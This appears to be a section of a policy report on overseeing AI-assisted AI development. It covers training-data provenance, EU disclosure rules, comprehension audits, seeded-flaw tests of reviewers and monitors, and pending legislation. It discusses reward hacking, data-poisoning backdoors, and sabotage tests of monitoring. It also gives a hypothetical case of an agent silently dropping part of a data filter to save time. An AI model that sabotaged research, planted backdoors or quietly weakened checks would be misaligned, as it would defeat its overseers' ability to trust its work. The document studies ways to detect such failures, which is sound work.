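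After pretraining, Microsoft openly used AI-written material. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly collected the model's own successful reasoning and fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on around a million examples at a time. It trained three specialist models and then taught one model to imitate all of them. Language models also rewrote multiple-choice questions and proofs as open-ended problems, improved vague task descriptions, and created more than 150 environments with 130,000 tasks for practising tool use. AI judges supplied part of the reward.

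A recall would depend heavily on records of these later stages. Microsoft's self-generated examples came from several checkpoints, and a habit learned at one of them could pass into the next round of training. Engineers can reject examples that contain reward hacking, but if they discover a new hack later, they need to know which checkpoint wrote each example. The report isn't meant to be that detailed. It names Alibaba's Qwen3-30B as the model that judged the quality of code-related web pages, but describes the builder of the software environments only as "an LLM agent".

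### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure about synthetic data. Every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, even an open-source one, must publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form, which covers all stages of training.

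In the section on synthetic data, the company must say whether it created any to train the model, or had someone else do so, and whether the data was text, images, audio or video. It must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, and link to their summaries where these exist. It must also give information about other generators, including its own unreleased models. Feedback from an AI model during reinforcement learning counts as synthetic data, so Microsoft would presumably have to answer "yes" for MAI-Thinking-1 despite its pretraining policy.

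These links could create a rough public chain from one model to the next, but the form would be of little use in a recall. Companies don't have to report their prompts, filters, human checks or amount of synthetic data, or whether they used AI to clean data or add descriptions to it. They give the total size of their training text in one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Public datasets go in a different section, where a developer that downloaded synthetic datasets would name the larger ones but wouldn't have to identify the models that wrote them. The European Commission limited the detail partly to protect trade secrets, and it designed the summary mainly to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

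The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major provider.

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not check whether particular works were in the training data. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels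 for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores a request can receive another and then a fine.

### Missing labels and better samples

Labels on AI output could help developers who collect text from the web. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. These marks come too late for the AI text already on the web, and people can remove many of them. Copying text into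 a new file discards any mark stored in the original file's metadata, and rewording can destroy a mark hidden in the choice of words.

Editing makes authorship less clear. If an engineer rewrites half of a grader that an agent drafted, neither "human" nor "AI" is an accurate label. The record should keep the hashes of both versions so a reviewer can see what the engineer changed. For web text of uncertain origin, "unknown" is a better entry than "human", because "human" could lead a reviewer to skip the text.

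Even a complete record doesn't show whether an item is good. The three-line grader could have a signed entry for every step, from the engineer's request to the final build, and still be faulty, so someone has to read or test it.

Provenance records can reduce how much people have to read. Suppose 20 model versions wrote a collection of 100 million documents, and one version wrote a million of them, 10% of which are faulty. If the other documents are sound, the overall fault rate is 0.1%, and a reviewer needs to read 2,995 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing a faulty one. If the records identify the version behind each document, the reviewer can read 29 from each version, or 580 in total, for the same chance. A reviewer who finds a faulty document also knows which version to examine more closely.

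This works even if some labels are wrong. If half the documents attributed to the faulty version came from other versions, the fault rate in that group would be 5%, and the reviewer would need 59 documents per version, or 1,180 in total. Errors in the records do much more damage to a recall, because one missing link can hide every model further down the chain.

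## Tests of human review: comprehension audits and seeded flaws

A provenance record can show who approved a change, but not whether that person understood it or would have noticed a fault. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to test this. Some involve questioning people about work they are responsible for. Others measure how many faults reviewers miss, using faults planted deliberately or found later.

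### Examining people about their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose the comprehension audit, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as in a thesis defence, to judge whether they understand it. The auditors examine a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. One contribution may include many pull requests or the work of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, even if agents wrote every line.

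The auditors need expert knowledge and about two weeks to learn the company's systems. They then choose contributions within a fixed budget, some because they are important or new, and others because of warning signs, such as a team that merges more code with fewer review comments. They should also pick some at random, because the warning signs are unreliable and only a random sample can reveal trends across the company.

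Next, they study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the contributors. They may use AI to navigate this material, but must understand the work well enough to lead the meeting themselves. If a contribution looks well understood or low-risk, they can drop it and write a short report explaining why, unless they chose it at random.

The contributors learn about the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which should leave too little time to catch up on work they never understood. In the meeting, which lasts perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the contribution does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say so if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors are judging what people knew when they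 approved it.

The contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. They do not have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. Each important question needs at least one contributor who can answer it, but no single person has to know everything.

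The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a conditional pass, the team must fill a less critical gap by a deadline. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

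### An audit of a data filter

Suppose a company tests its models on a set of exam questions. It has to keep those questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers would score misleadingly high. A team of three asks an agent to speed up the filter that removes web pages containing the questions. The agent writes 6,000 lines of code, the code passes its tests, and a colleague approves every pull request. The company then uses the filter to prepare a new model's training data.

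The auditors choose this contribution because it affects all the training data. In the meeting, the team lead correctly explains how the filter recognises a question and why it allows small differences in wording. When an auditor asks what happens to very long pages, the lead says that the filter splits them and checks each part. The auditor asks to see this in the code, and an engineer finds that the agent removed that step to save time. The filter therefore checks only the first 2,000 words, and nobody knows how many exam questions got through.

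The team fails because it misunderstood a central part of the code, even though it answered every question about the design. The company can't release the new model until the team has repaired the filter, searched the long pages for exam questions, and shown the auditors that it understands the code. The company also needs provenance records to find any other models trained on data that went through the filter.

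Now suppose the lead had known about the 2,000-word limit and accepted it because few pages are that long. This could be a bad decision, since one long page might contain an entire exam, but the team would probably pass. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to respond to errors of scientific judgement with recommendations instead of failures. In one of their fictional cases, an engineer passes despite being unable to justify discarding an odd test result.

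The audit therefore tests whether people understand the work, so a team with a faulty filter can pass. But a lead who knows about the limit can reconsider it when the model's exam scores look suspiciously high. Without that knowledge, the lead would have no reason to check the long pages.

### How many audits are enough

The sample-size formula for documents also works for audits. If people don't understand 25% of contributions, the chance that 16 random audits all miss the problem is $0.75^{16} \approx 0.01002$, just above 1%. A 99% chance of finding at least one failure therefore takes 17 audits. If people don't understand 5% of contributions, it takes 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

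| Contributions not understood | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The figures in the table are correct only if auditors recognise every team that doesn't understand its work. If half of those teams convince the auditors that they do, the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 35.

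One failed audit gives little information about how common failures are. If one of 17 random audits fails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15% and 29%, so the company can't tell an isolated lapse from a general loss of understanding. Estimating a rate near 25% to within five percentage points would take about 290 audits, or nearly three years at the pilot's planned pace of two audits a week.

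Fixing the failures that audits find also does little to lower the failure rate. Suppose a company produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and its staff don't understand 250 of them. Seventeen random audits would find about four of those, and fixing them would leave about 246. To lower the rate substantially, audits would have to change how other teams work. Experiments on accountability suggest that people check more carefully when they may have to justify a decision, but here each contribution would have less than a 2% chance of an audit. Teams would probably take that chance seriously only if the company enforced the halt on releases.

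### Planting faults for reviewers to find

Pistillo and colleagues propose a more direct test of review. A company would plant known faults, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among its agents' ordinary work. It would then measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Planting faults throughout the agents' work, including where there is no monitoring, would also expose gaps in coverage.

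US regulators require tests with known answers in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to measure how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples with known results alongside those of real patients, without being told the results. In both cases the examiner knows the right answer, so a missed weapon or a wrong result counts as an error. When a code reviewer approves a change and nobody finds a fault later, the change may have had no fault, or everyone may have missed one.

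The weapon in the airport test exists only on the screen. An AI company could similarly show reviewers an altered copy of a grader or dataset and leave the original unchanged. Otherwise, a planted flaw that every reviewer missed could reach a training run, and in experiments as few as 250 malicious documents have been enough to create a backdoor.

The proposed miss rate needs a stricter definition because it counts only faults that get past both the monitors and the people. Suppose a company plants 100 faults, its monitors flag 80, and people read ten of those and recognise eight. The miss rate is 20%, but nobody acted on the other 72 flagged faults. At Anthropic, where people read about one flag in 2,000, most planted faults could count as caught without anyone seeing them. Companies should therefore report separately how many faults go unflagged, unread and unrecognised.

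A company could measure how well its readers perform by adding transcripts with planted faults to their queue. If five of the 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week had planted faults, the company would have 50 results in ten weeks. If readers caught 40, their true success rate on planted faults would probably be between 66% and 90%. If they also found 12 real faults, and caught real faults at the same 80% rate, the transcripts would probably have contained about 15, so readers would have missed about three.

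This estimate works only if planted faults are as hard to recognise as real ones. Test designers can plant only faults they have thought of, but reviewers may miss real faults because nobody has thought of them.

Test results may also be too optimistic because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They may read more slowly or learn to recognise the test designer's style. Unannounced tests throughout the year would help, since reviewers couldn't limit their extra care to a known test week. If the constant possibility of a test made reviewers more careful all year, the results would be realistic and review would improve.

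A company could use the same method to test decisions by having agents submit deliberately flawed proposals, such as one to launch a costly training run, and counting how many the responsible people reject. Anthropic's experiment with analysts could not test this because it included no bad options.

Apollo Research has used planted failures to test automated monitors, but no AI company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

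### From the agent's action to the repair

A reviewer who recognises every problem may still do so too late. Pistillo and colleagues propose a second measure, the total of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to the repair. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, 89% of the total came after a person had started looking. Companies should publish the three delays separately, because the total doesn't show where the time went. They should also report separately any flags that AI agents resolved without a person. Otherwise a company could lower its average delay by letting agents close more flags.

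The measure covers only problems that a monitor flags. The error that exposed written reasoning to Anthropic's reward code affected three models, but it would not have raised the company's average while nobody knew about it.

Companies could report how many training steps or episodes a fault affected before they repaired it. Hours are the wrong unit for training material because the harm from a delay depends on when training happens. A two-day delay between flag and repair causes no harm if training on the dataset starts next month, but in the middle of reinforcement learning it could be enough for a model to learn to cheat.

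### Studying what reviewers missed

Chan and colleagues propose two related measures. In the first, a company would instruct an AI system to undermine research in a closed copy of its working environment, and measure how often its normal oversight caught the attempt. This would measure how well the company detects sabotage, but not how likely a model is to attempt it uninstructed. The closed environment also makes the test less realistic. Researchers have run some experiments of this kind, though not necessarily in settings that resemble companies' real work.

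The second measure is a retrospective study of defects. The company takes random samples of its agents' pull requests, data analyses and training-run monitoring logs. For each item, it records whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review that was and how much AI helped. It also records any defects, how serious they were, and whether someone found them during review, after review but before use, or only after use. Over time, the company could compare items that people read closely with those they skimmed or didn't read.

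Comparing the number of faults that survive close and quick review can mislead because companies tend to review risky changes more closely. Suppose 100 risky changes contain 20 faults and close review catches 12, while 100 routine changes contain four faults and quick review catches one. Close review looks worse because it missed eight faults and quick review missed three, even though close review caught 60% of the faults and quick review caught 25%. Randomly assigning some changes to close or quick review would make the comparison fair.

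The study also depends on someone eventually finding the defects. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. They rate this the most demanding of their oversight measures for companies to carry out, partly because people and AI often each write part of the same item.

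Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and include no threshold at which a company must act. This is a fair criticism of relying on them to decide when to slow or stop work for safety. But a retrospective study, unlike a comprehension audit, could show which kinds of review are worth the time.

### Matching the review to the risk

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of review for code that agents write at banks and other regulated companies. At the strictest level, a person approves the plan before the agent writes any code, and later approves the release. At the middle level, the agent writes and tests the code, and a person approves the release. At the lowest level, software releases the code automatically and monitors it afterwards.

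The level of review depends on whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, how easily the company can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data is. For example, a change to a bank's threshold for approving loans gets the strictest review. A date filter in a mobile app gets the middle level, and a new pipeline for an internal test environment gets the lowest.

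By these criteria, most reward code would also get the lowest level. It is internal, it often contains no personal data, and engineers can restore the previous version in seconds. But restoring the old grader does not undo what a model has already learned from the new one. An AI company would need to consider how much training a change affects, whether anyone would notice a fault without reading the code, and whether fixing it would require retraining the model. Shared grading code and pretraining filters would then get stricter review than a change to the colours of an internal dashboard, and would be at the strictest level.

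One of Kang's rules moves a change up if it feeds into a critical function. If an AI company listed model training as critical, changes to graders would move up, but so would changes to nearly all training infrastructure, and reviewers would again have more than they could read. The company would still have to rank training code by how much harm a fault could do.

This also affects speed. Kang estimates that the scheme would keep about 91% of the speed of unreviewed agents, assuming that 70% of changes need no human approval, 20% get the middle level and 10% the strictest. Under his assumptions about speed at each level, the figure would fall to 74% if only 10% of training code needed no approval, 50% got the middle level and 40% the strictest. These are all estimates, since nobody has tested the scheme in production.

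An AI company should also change two details of the scheme. The scheme is supposed to choose the strictest level when the risk is uncertain, but the published algorithm assigns customer-facing code to the middle level before it checks for uncertainty. The uncertainty check should come first. A category of changes can move down a level after 20 clean releases in a row, if it meets further conditions. Even if 5% of changes were faulty, there would be a 36% chance of 20 clean releases in a row ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). As with Meta's RADAR, training code with a clean record may still have faults that nobody has noticed, so people should read a sample closely before the company relaxes the rules.

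### Objections and replies

The first objection to comprehension audits is their cost. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, or about seven staff hours per audit. That is a small amount of time for a large AI company. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because they need the same rare skills as the researchers they examine. A halted release could also cost far more than the audit itself, and the pilot would not include binding halts.

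Nobody has run this pilot yet, and its results might be hard to interpret. If auditors found few gaps, either the staff understood their work or the auditors missed the gaps, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot could not distinguish between these. A possible check is to include a few engineers who had no part in the contribution, without telling the auditors. If the auditors passed them, it would mean that people can pass by talking well about code in general.

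Teams might also cram before the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. Cramming would at least help the team understand its contribution, but it would make the results unrepresentative of contributions for which nobody crammed.

Auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or gives them access voluntarily. There are only a few leading AI companies, so losing one as a client could seriously hurt an auditor's business. The proposed safeguards include a board that oversees the auditors and, ideally, a legal requirement for external audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. Without such a requirement, this problem seems hard to solve.

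Another worry is that an engineer could be scapegoated for not understanding a system that no one could have understood in the time available. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team is responsible as a group, an executive has to organise the repairs, and a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. These rules would help, but coworkers will still know whose work delayed a release. Auditors could make the process fairer by also reporting how much work managers assigned the team and how much time they allowed for review.

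Competitive pressure could lead companies to weaken the audits when a rival is about to release a model. Shared legal requirements would reduce this pressure, at least among the companies they cover. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to employees', which would make audits easier to introduce. But neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

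Finally, AI reviewers may come to outperform people, and testing people could then slow research without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until a company has made a strong case that the replacement is safe. As with code review, the safety of replacing people may depend on whether the AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots. Companies could get evidence on this by giving the same planted faults to people, to AI reviewers, and to people working with AI. If people added nothing even with enough time to read, that would be a good reason to use them elsewhere, at least for the kinds of fault tested.

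### Proposals in California and Congress

According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require AI companies to report how automated their research is. These reports would resemble the automation levels that Anthropic already publishes voluntarily. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes further recommendations, including independent testing during training and a power to limit AI systems that develop their own successors. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the comprehension audit proposal, was one of four experts who advised on the agency's report.

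These recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). California has already passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Such organisations could one day carry out comprehension audits.

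Reporting automation levels would not test human review, because even when AI leads a task, a person still approves the outputs and could do so without understanding them. Since an average level can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a level for each kind of task and to identify any such lines of research. They recommend that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, develop a reporting standard that includes the seeded-flaw tests and the review delays.

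A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models, and to have an independent auditor check each year whether they follow it. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation, with access to unredacted records, to assess their risks continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

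The summary does not mention reporting automation levels or testing human reviewers. The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reports. If it became law, it could block much of what California's report recommends. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.
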